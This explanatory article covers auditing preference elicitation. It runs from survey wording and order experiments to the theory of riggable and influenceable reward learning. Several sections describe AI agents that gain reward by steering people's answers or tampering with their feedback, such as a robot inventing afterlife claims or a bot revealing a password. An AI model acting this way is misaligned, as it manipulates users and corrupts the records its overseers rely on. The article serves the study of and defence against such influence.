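# Auditing preference elicitation for influence on the answers it records

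## What it means for a questioner to shape the answers

Preference elicitation is the practice of finding out what people want by asking them. Pollsters do it, as do doctors who talk a patient through possible treatments, and AI assistants increasingly do it before they recommend a product or start on a task. People's answers depend in part on which questions they are asked, how the questions are worded, and what order they come in. Auditing preference elicitation means trying to measure how different the recorded answers would have been if someone had asked differently.

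In one scenario from *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on AI assistants that ask questions before they answer, a buyer wants a smart lock for the front door. The lock needs a keypad, it has to be installed within a week, and a neighbour must be able to get in to look after the cat. The buyer hasn't said who should install the lock, so the assistant asks. It could ask "Would you rather install it yourself or have someone do it?", "Do you want to save the cost of an installer?" or "Do you want to be sure that a professional has fitted it?" A buyer with no strong view could easily say yes to either of the last two, and the assistant's choice of question would then determine who installs the lock and how much the buyer pays.

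### Terms and notation

An elicitation policy is the rule by which a questioner decides what to ask next, and in what words and order, given the answers so far. A printed questionnaire also follows a policy, a very simple one that does not depend on the answers. For a language model, the policy can be a page of instructions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes one such prompt, under which the model asks one question per turn, offers graded options that are easy to answer, and writes a profile of the user when the turns run out. Each preference in the profile has a name, a description, a value from 1 to 5 and a note of what the user said to support it. A second assistant then works from the profile. This profile is the recorded preference, meaning what the questioner writes down or infers as the person's preference, which may differ from what the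 person holds.

Developers can also train the policy. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) generated questions and answers from user profiles, then removed the answers step by step. A model learned to ask the questions that would recover the missing information, with general questions before specific ones. This method treats the profile as given before the questioning starts, an assumption that an audit has to test.

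Y(p) is the answer a given person would give under policy p, and Y(q) is the answer the same person would give under policy q. Only one of these potential answers can be observed at a time, because nobody can come fresh to the same question twice. Influence is a causal effect of the policy on the recorded preference, meaning that the same person would have had a different record under another policy. If the questioner records the answer as given, there is influence when Y(p) and Y(q) differ. If the questioner infers a score from a conversation, the record also depends on the inference, so an auditor who wants to isolate the effect of the questions has to apply the same inference rule under both policies.

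Auditors can't observe the same person's answer under both policies, so they mostly compare groups. They randomly assign people to arms, each with one policy, and estimate the average of Y(p) minus the average of Y(q). Suppose that 60 of 100 buyers in one arm say they would fit the lock themselves, compared with 45 of 100 in the other, and ignore sampling error. The average influence is 15 percentage points. The share of buyers whose own answer depended on the policy could be as low as 15%, if all the changes were in the same direction, or as high as 95%, if many buyers changed in each direction and most of the changes cancelled out. An average difference of zero therefore does not rule out influence on individuals.

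Under this definition, influence is always relative to another policy, so an auditor cannot tell from a difference between p and q which of them distorted the answers. People's answers also vary when the policy stays the same. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one person rating chatbot replies gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. If the wording had differed each time, an auditor might have attributed the variation to the wording. For people like this, it is better to treat each policy as producing a spread of possible answers, and influence as a change in that spread.

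### Three ways the record can change

Two arms may end up with different records simply because their policies asked about different matters. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) describes a novice buying hiking boots who can state a size, a price and a colour but has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole. An assistant that explains how tread affects safe footing will end up with an entry on lug depth, while one that sticks to size and price will not. The two records need not contradict each other, and in the paper's model they cannot, because the buyer has a target item in mind throughout and the conversation only determines which of its features the buyer can talk about.

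The researchers tested the idea on 25 people shopping for a sweater, each of whom considered ten features. Nobody could immediately state a preference on all ten. People stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. The researchers counted any preference a person then wrote down, so the figures don't show whether different examples would have led to a different preference. If they would, some of what looks like better coverage is the examples steering people toward particular preferences.

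A question's wording may also change the answer without changing the attitude behind it. For example, people who would not "forbid" a speech may still decline to "allow" it. A clear illustration comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train an AI system on people's comparisons of its behaviour. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the scoring rules of a small delivery game and then showed them pairs of routes. One group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" A second was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and chose the route that collected more points along the way more often than the first group did. A third was asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?", but the shift in its answers was too small to be significant. Because everyone had learned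 the same scoring rules, the groups should have valued the same things in the game and differed only in how they turned those values into an answer.

With nine people per arm and a small effect, this is weak evidence of how large the influence is. People in different arms may also have been answering different questions, since asking about "better immediate outcomes" is not the same as asking "which do you prefer". Deciding when a rewording becomes a new question is partly a matter of judgement, so an auditor has to say in advance which wordings count as equivalent.

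Finally, the questioning may change the attitude itself. During a Swedish general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, asked people how they meant to vote and surveyed them on issues that divided the two coalitions. By sleight of hand they then altered the replies to place each person in the opposite camp, invited them to explain "their" positions, and asked about the vote again. People noticed no more than 22% of the altered replies. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, cites this work as evidence that such a swap shifts voting intentions. Wu also had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot replies, as is done in AI training, and found that detection was even lower. When the next page presented the rejected reply as their choice, they caught only 9% of the swaps.

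The evidence that altered answers have a lasting effect is weaker than the evidence that people fail to notice the alteration. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran the procedure in Argentina and saw no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident about the altered replies, including those they had not noticed were altered. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, but claims this only "at least momentarily". All of these experiments rely on deceit, unlike an ordinary choice of wording. They matter for AI assistants mainly because an assistant may summarize a user's wishes wrongly and then ask the user to elaborate, which is close to the same procedure, though unplanned.

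An auditor cannot distinguish these cases with a single comparison between arms. The auditor has to look at what each policy asked about, then ask everyone the same question afterwards to see whether the difference persists. Even a persistent difference could arise because people want to stay consistent with their earlier answers rather than because their attitudes have changed.

### Why a learner raises the stakes

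A badly worded questionnaire asks everyone the same questions, and critics can examine the wording because it doesn't change. A system that models how people answer can find the wording that will influence a particular person's answers, and it has an incentive to do so if its reward depends on the answers it records.

In the lock example, suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant earns a reward of 1 whenever the buyer accepts its recommendation. Buyers recorded as wanting to fit the lock themselves accept 90% of the time, because suitable locks are easy to find. Those recorded as wanting an installer accept 60% of the time, because installers are busy that week. If the plain question splits buyers evenly, the assistant earns 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75 on average. If the question about saving the fee produces a 70–30 split in favour of self-fitting and the acceptance rates stay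 the same, it earns 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. Training that favours higher reward will then favour the question about the fee, even if no buyer is better off for it. The assistant doesn't have to model persuasion or intend to persuade; it is enough that one answer leads to more reward and that the wording affects which answer buyers give. Theorists call a learning process riggable when its expected conclusion depends in this way on the learner's policy, and uninfluenceable when the conclusion is determined by facts the policy can't affect.

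The assumption that buyers accept at the same rate after a leading question may not be generous to the system. An experiment by Zheng and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that people would reject a recommendation because it rests on a wrong record. The researchers assigned 90 people to an assistant that asked two clarifying questions first and 90 to one that answered directly. Some of the recommendations broke a requirement stated in the scenario. People who had answered questions spent less time checking, reported more satisfaction, and more often accepted the recommendation unchanged, mistakes included. They were also more likely to let a mistake through when it fell in a part of the decision that one of the questions had covered. Their recommendations were also tailored to their answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the tailoring. Still,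 acceptance and reported satisfaction are poor independent checks on a record if the questioning raises both.

Ratings can also be influenced by the system that collects them. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* reports three laboratory experiments in which the rating a recommender displayed acted as an anchor for the rating a viewer then gave. A system that learns from such ratings is partly learning from its own output. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue more generally in *Constructive Alignment* that most work on alignment treats preferences as targets outside the system, and so leaves out the system's part in changing them. A developer who measures success only by agreement with the recorded preference cannot detect this influence, because agreement can rise whether the system adapts to a person's preferences or changes them.

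### Intent and effect

A difference between arms shows influence, but it doesn't establish that somebody was steering. Influence only requires that the answers differ, while steering in the ordinary sense means choosing a policy because of the answers it will produce. In their route experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues openly steered people towards answers that suit a given training algorithm, but one of their questions had an effect they had not intended. In a version of the game with tunnels that send the vehicle to a random spot, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" so that people would give weight to where the vehicle ended up. Answers moved only slightly in that direction, but they moved significantly towards rewarding good decisions, which a different question was meant to encourage. That experiment had ten people per arm, so the result may not hold up, though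 it is plausible.

The 15-point gap over the smart lock could come from a designer who wanted to sell fewer installations, a learner that had drifted towards the answer with the higher reward, or a copywriter who thought the question about the fee sounded friendlier. The recorded answers would look identical in each case, so an auditor would need other evidence to identify the cause, such as the training objective, the record of design decisions, or a second training run with the rewards reversed to see whether the wording changes too. The absence of a gap would not prove good intentions either, since people can try to steer answers and fail. Not all influence is objectionable. Explaining lug depth to a novice is influence by the definition used here, and most novices would presumably be glad of it.

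### What a true answer could be

Asking whether a question disturbed an attitude assumes that the attitude already existed, which psychologists doubt for many choices. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews two decades of experiments and concludes that people often form their preferences while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Such preferences are called constructed preferences. In one experiment, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, people considered two bets. The safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The riskier one had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 and otherwise lost 5. Asked to choose, people split about evenly, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer one put a higher price on the riskier one. Choosing and pricing should give the same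 ranking, and nothing in the data shows that either ranking is the real one. For a preference of this kind, there may be no fact about what the person would have said without any influence, and an audit can establish at most that two policies produce different answers. This does not make every answer arbitrary. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest treating a preference as genuine to the extent that it holds over time and across equivalent wordings, predicts what the person does, and fits with related attitudes. The lock buyer's need for a keypad would probably meet these criteria, but the view on who should fit the lock might not.

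### The main designs

Auditors can choose from four main designs. One depends on a fixed protocol, a set of questions whose wording and order are decided in advance and do not adapt to the person or the learner. Another has to deal with carry-over, the effect of answering one question or interview on answers to a later one.

| Design | Comparison | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Split-ballot experiment | Random parts of one sample get different versions of a question or questionnaire | Does this wording or order change the recorded answers? |
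| Held-out reference | The learner's records against answers from a fixed protocol, kept out of its training and control | Does the learner's record differ from what a fixed questionnaire finds? |
| Repeated questioning | The same person's answers on two occasions, under the same policy or different ones | Do the answers last, and how much is carry-over? |
| Counterfactual questioning | Answers on record against an estimate of the answers under another policy | What would a policy that these people never faced have recorded? |

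## What theory says a comparison of policies can reveal

The theory behind these designs comes from work on AI systems that must learn what people want while already acting on it. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system, the agent, to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function assigns a reward to each course of events. When nobody can write down a function that captures what people want, the agent has to learn one, often by asking people. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn the function and pursue it at the same time. Such an agent has the same incentive as the smart-lock assistant to elicit the answers that bring the most reward.

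### The child who asks a parent

In their running example, a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor asks one parent, whose answer becomes the child's goal. The child earns a reward of 10 if the goal is banking and 1 if it is medicine, because the example assumes that rewards are easier to earn in banking. In an audit's terms, the choice of parent is the elicitation policy and the resulting goal is the recorded preference.

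Four kinds of family are possible. Both parents may answer "banker" (BB), both may answer "doctor" (DD), or the mother may answer "banker" and the father "doctor" (BD), or the reverse (DB). How far the child can steer the outcome depends on how likely each kind of family is. These starting probabilities are called the prior, and the paper works through three different priors.

If the parents always agree, and BB and DD are equally likely, asking either parent tells the child which kind of family it lives in, so the process is uninfluenceable. If all four kinds are equally likely, each parent answers "banker" half the time, so the choice of parent doesn't make banking more likely and the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because in a family where the parents disagree, the child's career depends on which one it asks. If the mother is certain to answer "banker" and the father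 "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask.

| Prior | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Families where the choice of parent matters | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BB and DD, 1/2 each | 1/2 | 1/2 | None | Uninfluenceable |
| All four kinds, 1/4 each | 1/2 | 1/2 | Half | Unriggable but influenceable |
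| BD for certain | 1 | 0 | All | Riggable |

### The definitions in symbols

Let h be a complete history of questions and answers, μ the environment (here, the kind of family), ξ the prior over environments, and p a policy. A learning process ρ is any rule that turns a history into probabilities for the possible reward functions R, written P(R | h, ρ). This definition is deliberately broad and covers even an agent that writes down its own goal and then reads it back.

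The process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule η, which assigns goals to environments, such that for every history

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ over μ of P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ).

The right goal depends only on which world the agent is in, and the history matters only as evidence about which world that is.

For the weaker property, let e(h) be the average of the reward functions that the process might settle on after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if

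Σ over h of P(h | p, ξ) × e(h)

is the same for every policy p, both from the start and from any point partway through. The agent may still decide how much it learns, but it cannot shift the expected conclusion in a direction it prefers. Every uninfluenceable process has this property.

The middle row of the table fails the stronger test. Suppose some rule η fixed the right goal for each family. A child who hears "banker" from the mother is in BB or BD with equal probability, and the process makes banking certain. The probabilities of banking in those two families must therefore average 1, which is possible only if η makes banking certain in BD. A child who hears "doctor" from the father is in DD or BD, and by the same reasoning η makes medicine certain in BD. Banking and medicine can't both be certain in BD, so no such rule exists.

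The stronger property assumes that there is already a fact to learn. Kanwal and Tran argue that questioning can construct a preference, in which case no η for that preference exists beforehand. A designer could still make the process uninfluenceable by tying the record to some other fact, such as what a particular questionnaire would have found.

### What a randomized comparison estimates

Armstrong and colleagues define a quantity D for any two policies p and q, which is the difference between the reward functions the agent can expect to learn under each:

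D(p, q) = Σ over h of P(h | p, ξ) × e(h) − Σ over h of P(h | q, ξ) × e(h).

In the example, a child who asks the mother ends up a banker with probability P(BB) + P(BD), and one who asks the father does so with probability P(BB) + P(DB). P(BB) cancels, so D is the difference between the banker's and the doctor's reward functions, multiplied by P(BD) − P(DB). D is zero for the first two priors and equals the full difference between the two reward functions for the third.

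In the paper, ξ describes what the agent believes before it asks anything. An auditor can replace it with the actual mix of people in a population, treating each person as one environment. Random assignment gives both arms the same mix on average, so the average record in each arm estimates one of the two sums. The difference between these averages estimates D for that population. The auditor needs to decide which policy each person meets, but doesn't need to know how the questioner works inside.

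The smart lock's gap is 15 percentage points, so the estimate is 0.15 times the difference between the two goals. With only 100 buyers in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 29 percentage points. In the route experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the algorithm learned only from people's answers, so the gap between the reward functions learned from two arms is also an estimate of D.

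A nonzero D for a single pair of policies proves that the process is riggable for that population, because the definition of an unriggable process requires equality across all policies. It does not show which record is the better guide to what people want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) suspect that the formal structure alone is sometimes not enough to settle that question.

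Showing that a process is riggable does not show that the agent gains from steering it under its present rewards. Suppose the mother is certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor". The child would get a reward of 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor, but asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 in either case. The child still does better by asking her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1, even though asking her is the worse move for a future banker and a future doctor alike. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They show that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the agent's best policy do this. A riggable process that looks harmless today could therefore become harmful if different answers led to higher rewards.

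A D of zero is much less informative. It covers only the two policies tested and random mixtures of them. In the parent example there are only two pure policies, so one comparison is enough. But an assistant that picks one of ten wordings at each of five turns, and gets a yes or a no each time, has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible decision points, which allows 10^31 policies. Opposite effects can also cancel within a single comparison if one policy pushes people one way after a "yes" and the other way after a "no". An auditor can guard against this by asking everyone the same first question and then randomizing separately among those who gave each answer.

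An earlier post by Armstrong, *Rigging is a form of wireheading* (2018), describes a bot that earns reward for admitting users to the private part of a forum if they are entitled to enter, which it checks by asking for a password. The bot can't rig the check if it can only ask for the password, but if it can write any message, it can tell users the password and collect the reward when they type it in. An auditor who compared two polite requests for the password would find no difference and miss the problem.

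### Why equal averages can hide a reversal

Armstrong and colleagues use chess to show that an agent can control what it learns without changing the average. A coin decides the agent's side. On heads it plays white and earns 1 if white wins, and on tails it plays black and earns 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions without changing which side it will play. It ends up with the "white wins" function half the time either way, on heads without the swap and on tails with it, so the process is unriggable and D is zero. The agent still gains from the swap because it then earns its reward by losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

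An auditor who compared only the averages would find 50% in both arms, although the swap reversed the conclusion in every game. Sorting the games by side would reveal the reversal. The agent would have the "white wins" function in 100% of the games it played as white in one arm and 0% in the other.

Rohin Shah, reviewing the paper in the *Alignment Newsletter* (2020), gives an example closer to ordinary questioning. A student who wants a late deadline asks the teacher, "Is the project due next week, or the week after?" when the honest answer would have been this week. This is rigging, and it would show up in the average deadline. But the student could also steer the teacher towards early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects, while keeping the overall mix of deadlines the same. The average would then not reveal that the student had influenced the deadlines to suit themselves.

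The remedy is to compare arms within groups that the questioning could not have affected, such as people who gave a certain answer before the study began. Armstrong's later post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021) explains why this often works. A process that is unriggable but influenceable depends on a coincidence. In the parent example, BD and DB must be exactly equally likely, and almost any new information makes one more likely than the other. Suppose all four kinds of family are equally likely and the child finds a diary showing that the mother will answer "banker", which leaves only BB and BD. Asking her now leads to banking for certain, while asking the father leads to it half the time. An auditor who had read the same diaries could look only at those families and find a 50-point gap between the arms.

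Without such information, no amount of data from single interviews would help. In the same post, Armstrong imagines a ghost that has its own view of the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child approaches. The child's choice of parent then makes no difference, because the ghost would have given the same answer through the other one. Yet if the ghost favours banking half the time, each combination of question and answer is exactly as likely as when all four kinds of family are equally common and the choice matters for half the children. An experiment in which each child asks one parent therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. A diary or a second interview with the other parent would distinguish them.

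The ghost illustrates a general theorem in the 2020 paper. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected conclusions, if one may invent enough environments. But the invented version can be strange. For the four equally likely families, one construction gives a child in BB the goal of "one and a half times banking minus half of medicine", which neither parent would ever recommend. So the theorem does not justify treating a zero average as proof that the questioner cannot influence a real preference.

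Even an uninfluenceable process can leave the person open to manipulation. Koen Holtman raised this in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's plain-language summary of the paper. An agent might be certain from the start that its goal is to make its teacher smile. No policy can change that conclusion, so D is zero for every pair of policies, but the agent still has a reason to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. An audit of the recorded preference would find nothing wrong, because the agent influences the person rather than the record.

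### Questioners that allow for their own wording

A leading question does the most damage when the questioner takes the answer at face value. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use the term "feedback tampering" for the general problem of an agent influencing the feedback from which it learns its goal. In one of their hypothetical cases, a robot that can collect rocks more easily than diamonds assures its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy great luxury in the afterlife, then asks which the user would prefer.

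They also describe a small grid world in which the agent can ask an expert or a fool what to collect. The expert answers correctly, while the fool approves of everything. An agent that believes both equally will usually earn more by asking the fool and collecting both rocks and diamonds. An agent that knows the fool approves of everything learns nothing from the fool's approval, so it gains nothing by asking. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. The agent's later belief, averaged over everything it might hear, equals its present belief, whatever it asks.

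Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the buyers in the lock example would rather fit the lock themselves. When asked whether they want to save the cost of an installer, all of them say yes, and so do 40% of the rest, which makes 70% in total. A questioner that takes answers at face value records 70% as wanting to fit the lock themselves. One that accounts for the wording's effect gives each buyer who said yes a 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 71%, probability of wanting to do so, and each buyer who said no a probability of zero. The average across all buyers is then 0.7 × 0.71, or 50%, the same as with a neutral question, though the record is less precise.

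This correction depends on how accurate the questioner's picture of how people respond is. If it wrongly believes that just 10% of the other buyers say yes, it gives each yes a probability of 0.5 ÷ 0.55, or 91%, and the average record rises to about 64%. Everitt and colleagues stress that the agent can't learn the right picture from its own data, because it never observes the true preference, so a designer has to supply that picture. A questioner can correct for a leading question, fail to do so, or overcorrect, so an auditor should compare the final records as well as the raw answers.

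In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) extend the problem to people who are still working out how to get what they want. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring such a person's preferences and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases. Their predictor observes what the person does, which is easier than preference elicitation, where the questions may change what there is to observe.

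Shah, by contrast, traces the same difficulty to training a robot's behaviour while keeping fixed the rule it uses to infer preferences. The robot can then learn to exploit the rule. Suppose it infers which fruit Alice likes from what she eats, and finds apples easier to handle than bananas. It can throw away the bananas, watch her eat an apple and conclude that she likes apples. Shah would train the behaviour and the rule together, though this can also fail if the starting assumptions are wrong.

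A questioner can also steer by deciding when to stop. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, an agent has to find out whether people prefer cake or death by asking two guards, one of whom always lies. It tries to work out which guard is truthful and adopts that guard's answer once it is sure. If the honest guard seems likely to say "cake" and death is easier to provide, the agent does better by never becoming sure. Asking one guard at random and accepting the answer is a proper learning process in Armstrong's sense, even though that guard will be the liar half the time, so an audit for influence does not test whether the recorded answers are accurate.

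Everitt and colleagues base their conclusions on causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. If no path of arrows leads from the agent's questions through the feedback to its reward, the agent has no incentive to tamper. Such a diagram can rule out an incentive if its arrows are right, but it can't show that one is present, because an arrow marks only a possible effect. An experiment can demonstrate an effect but can't rule out all effects. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes how researchers have since used related diagrams to define when an AI system is deceptive or manipulative.

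### Learning what a default policy would have found

Armstrong and colleagues also offer a way to repair a riggable process. The designer picks a default policy p, and the agent's goal becomes whatever the original process would have concluded if p had done the asking. In symbols,

P(R | η_p, μ) = Σ over h of P(h | p, μ) × P(R | h, ρ).

For each possible world, this method works out which histories the default policy would have produced and what the original process would have concluded from them. The agent may still ask whatever it likes, but the answers count only as evidence of what the default policy would have found. The paper compares this to a goal in an envelope. An agent told to pursue whatever goal the envelope contains in an hour can write the goal itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it must instead pursue the goal the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent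 on.

They tested the idea in a simulated four-by-three grid. The money was one step north of the agent's starting square, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Money was worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each move reduced the reward by 0.1. An agent that asked neither parent had a goal that was half banking and half medicine. The default policy was to ask the mother, so the researchers treated her answer as correct. They trained each agent 1,000 times by trial and error.

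| What the parents will answer | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own goal | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and acts on the answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
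| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and acts on the answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents can predict what the mother will answer. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money, while the standard agent takes five moves because only an answer it has heard can determine its goal. In the second case, the standard agent avoids a question whose answer would lower its score. It calculates its score as 4.9, which is half of 10 less 0.1 for the move, but money is worth nothing to a doctor.

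In the third case, the unriggable one, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. It scores 9.7 or 0.7 after three moves, an average of 5.2. Half the time the mother would have disagreed, and the agent is then left with only the −0.3 penalty for its moves. Averaging 5.2 and −0.3 gives 2.45. The counterfactual agent walks further and scores 5.0.

These results show that the incentives work as the theory predicts in a world built to contain them, but not how often real systems face such incentives. The 2.45 also depends on the researchers' decision to treat the mother as the authority. If they had chosen the father as the default, the standard agent's 5.2 would have been its true score. The counterfactual method preserves whatever the default policy would have found, including the effects of any influence the default itself has.

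Somebody therefore has to choose the default and work out what it would have found. In the grid this is easy, because the agent can learn exactly how each parent responds. For people, it takes a model of how they would have answered questions that nobody asked them, and the model has to be valid under both policies. Everitt and colleagues point out that the method can also ignore a genuine correction if the person would not have made it under the default. If the default questionnaire for hiking boots never mentions tread, and a buyer learns about tread during the conversation and asks for more of it, the method may disregard the request. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to avoid rigging have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

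A questioner could assign a random share of people to the default policy. The average of their records would estimate the average the default would have found among everyone else, but what it would have found for any one of those other people remains a prediction. Everitt and colleagues report that Armstrong has proposed a similar approach for systems that answer questions, randomizing whether anyone reads the answer so that the system can learn from cases in which its answer had no effect.

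## Randomized wording and order experiments in surveys

Survey researchers have experimented on their own questions since at least the 1940s. Their standard tool, the split-ballot experiment, estimates the average gap D between two policies that may differ by a single word.

### One change at a time

The researcher writes two versions of a question that differ in one feature, decides beforehand which answers count as equivalent, and then assigns respondents to a version at random. Frankovic's CBS News column *Forbid Or Allow?* lists several ways to do this: an interviewer can flip a coin or alternate between versions, and pollsters can use the last digit of a phone number or have a computer choose. Alternation is the weakest method, because an interviewer who knows which version comes next can affect who gets it, even unintentionally. Both groups answer the same questions until they reach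 the one that differs. For a yes-or-no question, the researcher then compares two percentages. If there are more options, the researcher compares the whole distribution of answers, since people can move from the middle of a scale to both ends without changing the average.

Researchers usually check that random assignment has produced similar groups by comparing traits such as age and education, and sometimes the assignment has gone wrong. *Web survey experiments on fully balanced, minimally balanced and unbalanced rating scales* (Liu and Cho, 2016) tested four ways of phrasing the same questions, but a programming error spoiled the randomization for the first 448 people in one experiment. Liu and Cho discarded those answers and recruited another 500 people.

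It is hard to change only one feature of a question. Fowler (2004), in *More on the value of split ballots*, compared two questions about dental care to see whether examples help. One version listed orthodontists and oral surgeons and asked when people last saw or talked to a dentist. The other dropped the list, but it also asked about going to a dentist's office. If the answers had differed, Fowler could not have known which change caused the difference. Changing even one word can also change what a question is about. In an experiment described in Pew Research Center's *‘Good jobs’ vs. ‘jobs’*, 60% of Americans thought plenty of jobs were available locally, but only 48% thought plenty of "good jobs" were.

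### Forbidding and not allowing

Donald Rugg published the best-known split-ballot experiment in 1941. Half the sample was asked "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and the other half was asked the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". In the first group, 75% would not allow the speeches, but in the second only 54% would forbid them, even though not allowing something means forbidding it.

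*Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) gives Rugg's figures as 62% and 46%, a gap of 16 points. The higher figures of 75% and 54% probably leave out people with no opinion. If these made up 17% of one half and 15% of the other, then 62 ÷ 0.83 gives 75 and 46 ÷ 0.85 gives 54. Random assignment makes the two halves comparable, but leaving these people out may make them less so if the wording affects who is willing to answer. Shares of 17% and 15% suggest that this wasn't a serious problem for Rugg. An auditor should still count the non-answers in each arm and calculate the gap with and without them.

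Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and found the gap again, though not on every subject they tried. Frankovic collects later examples. In New Zealand in 1989, 13% agreed that the law should allow speeches promoting racism, while 31% disagreed that it should forbid them. In the United States that year, 19% wanted the law to forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% did not want it to allow them. But in another American experiment from 1989, on a speech by an admitted communist, 34% would forbid it and 35% would not allow it. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013) reviewed such studies in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* and concluded that the size and even the direction of the gap vary from question to question, but a meta-analysis they cite found that, on average, people tend to answer "no" to both versions.

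Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap between "forbid" and "allow" questions. Rugg thought "forbid" made the "implied threat to civil liberties more apparent" (quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*). Schuman and Presser attributed the gap to tone, since "forbid" sounds harsh and "allow" can sound like encouragement. Others think it comes from people with no strong view, who won't endorse either proposal and so say "no" to whichever they get. The evidence for this is mixed. *Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016) cites one study in which the gap disappeared once the researchers excluded people who called themselves indifferent, and another in which people with more intense attitudes showed larger effects.

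*The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* reports experiments in which "forbid" and "allow" seemed to bring out similar attitudes, which people then translated differently into a "yes" or a "no". On this account, both questions are equally valid, and it is a mistake to treat "no, don't allow" and "yes, forbid" as the same answer. An auditor who accepts this should try to work out what each answer means under each wording, rather than look for a wording that doesn't affect the attitude.

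Holleman and colleagues favour a broader explanation, negativity bias, in which negative words carry more weight than their positive counterparts and are harder to agree with. They tested it on a Dutch website that compares users' opinions with political parties' positions. Before the 2014 local elections in Utrecht, they randomly assigned visitors to versions of the site in which 16 of the 30 statements appeared in either positive or negative form. The analysis covered 31,112 users. For six statements that used words such as "ban" in place of "allow", negative wording raised the average opinion of the thing in question from 3.03 to 3.08 on a five-point scale.

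The effect varies widely around that average. The researchers estimate that for 80% of such statements it lies between −0.59 and +0.69 points, a nearly symmetrical range around zero, so an auditor who tested only one statement could find a sizeable effect in either direction. The effect was also concentrated among users with little education or interest in politics. Measured against the spread between statements, it was 0.39 standard deviations for the least politically sophisticated group and 0.06 for the most. If an AI system asked leading questions only of the least sophisticated users, an average across all users would understate its influence on them.

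Wording also affects answers to non-political questions. Kamoen and colleagues ran twelve split-ballot experiments, each with roughly 200 people, in which readers rated a text using thirteen pairs of opposites. Five pairs showed a wording effect that held up across the experiments. On a scale of about seven points, readers judged a text 0.59 points more personal if they were asked how impersonal it was than if they were asked how personal it was.

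### The order of two questions

In an order experiment, everyone answers the same two questions in the same words, but half of the people get them in reverse order. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, repeated one that Schuman and Presser had run in 1979. One question asks about legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children, and the other asks about legal abortion when there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. In 1979, 60.7% of Americans supported the married woman's right to an abortion when her case came first, and 48.1% did when it came second. In 2014 the figures were 65.0% and 54.8%. The order hardly affected support in the case of a defect, which in 1979 was 84.0% when that question came first and 83.0% when it came second.

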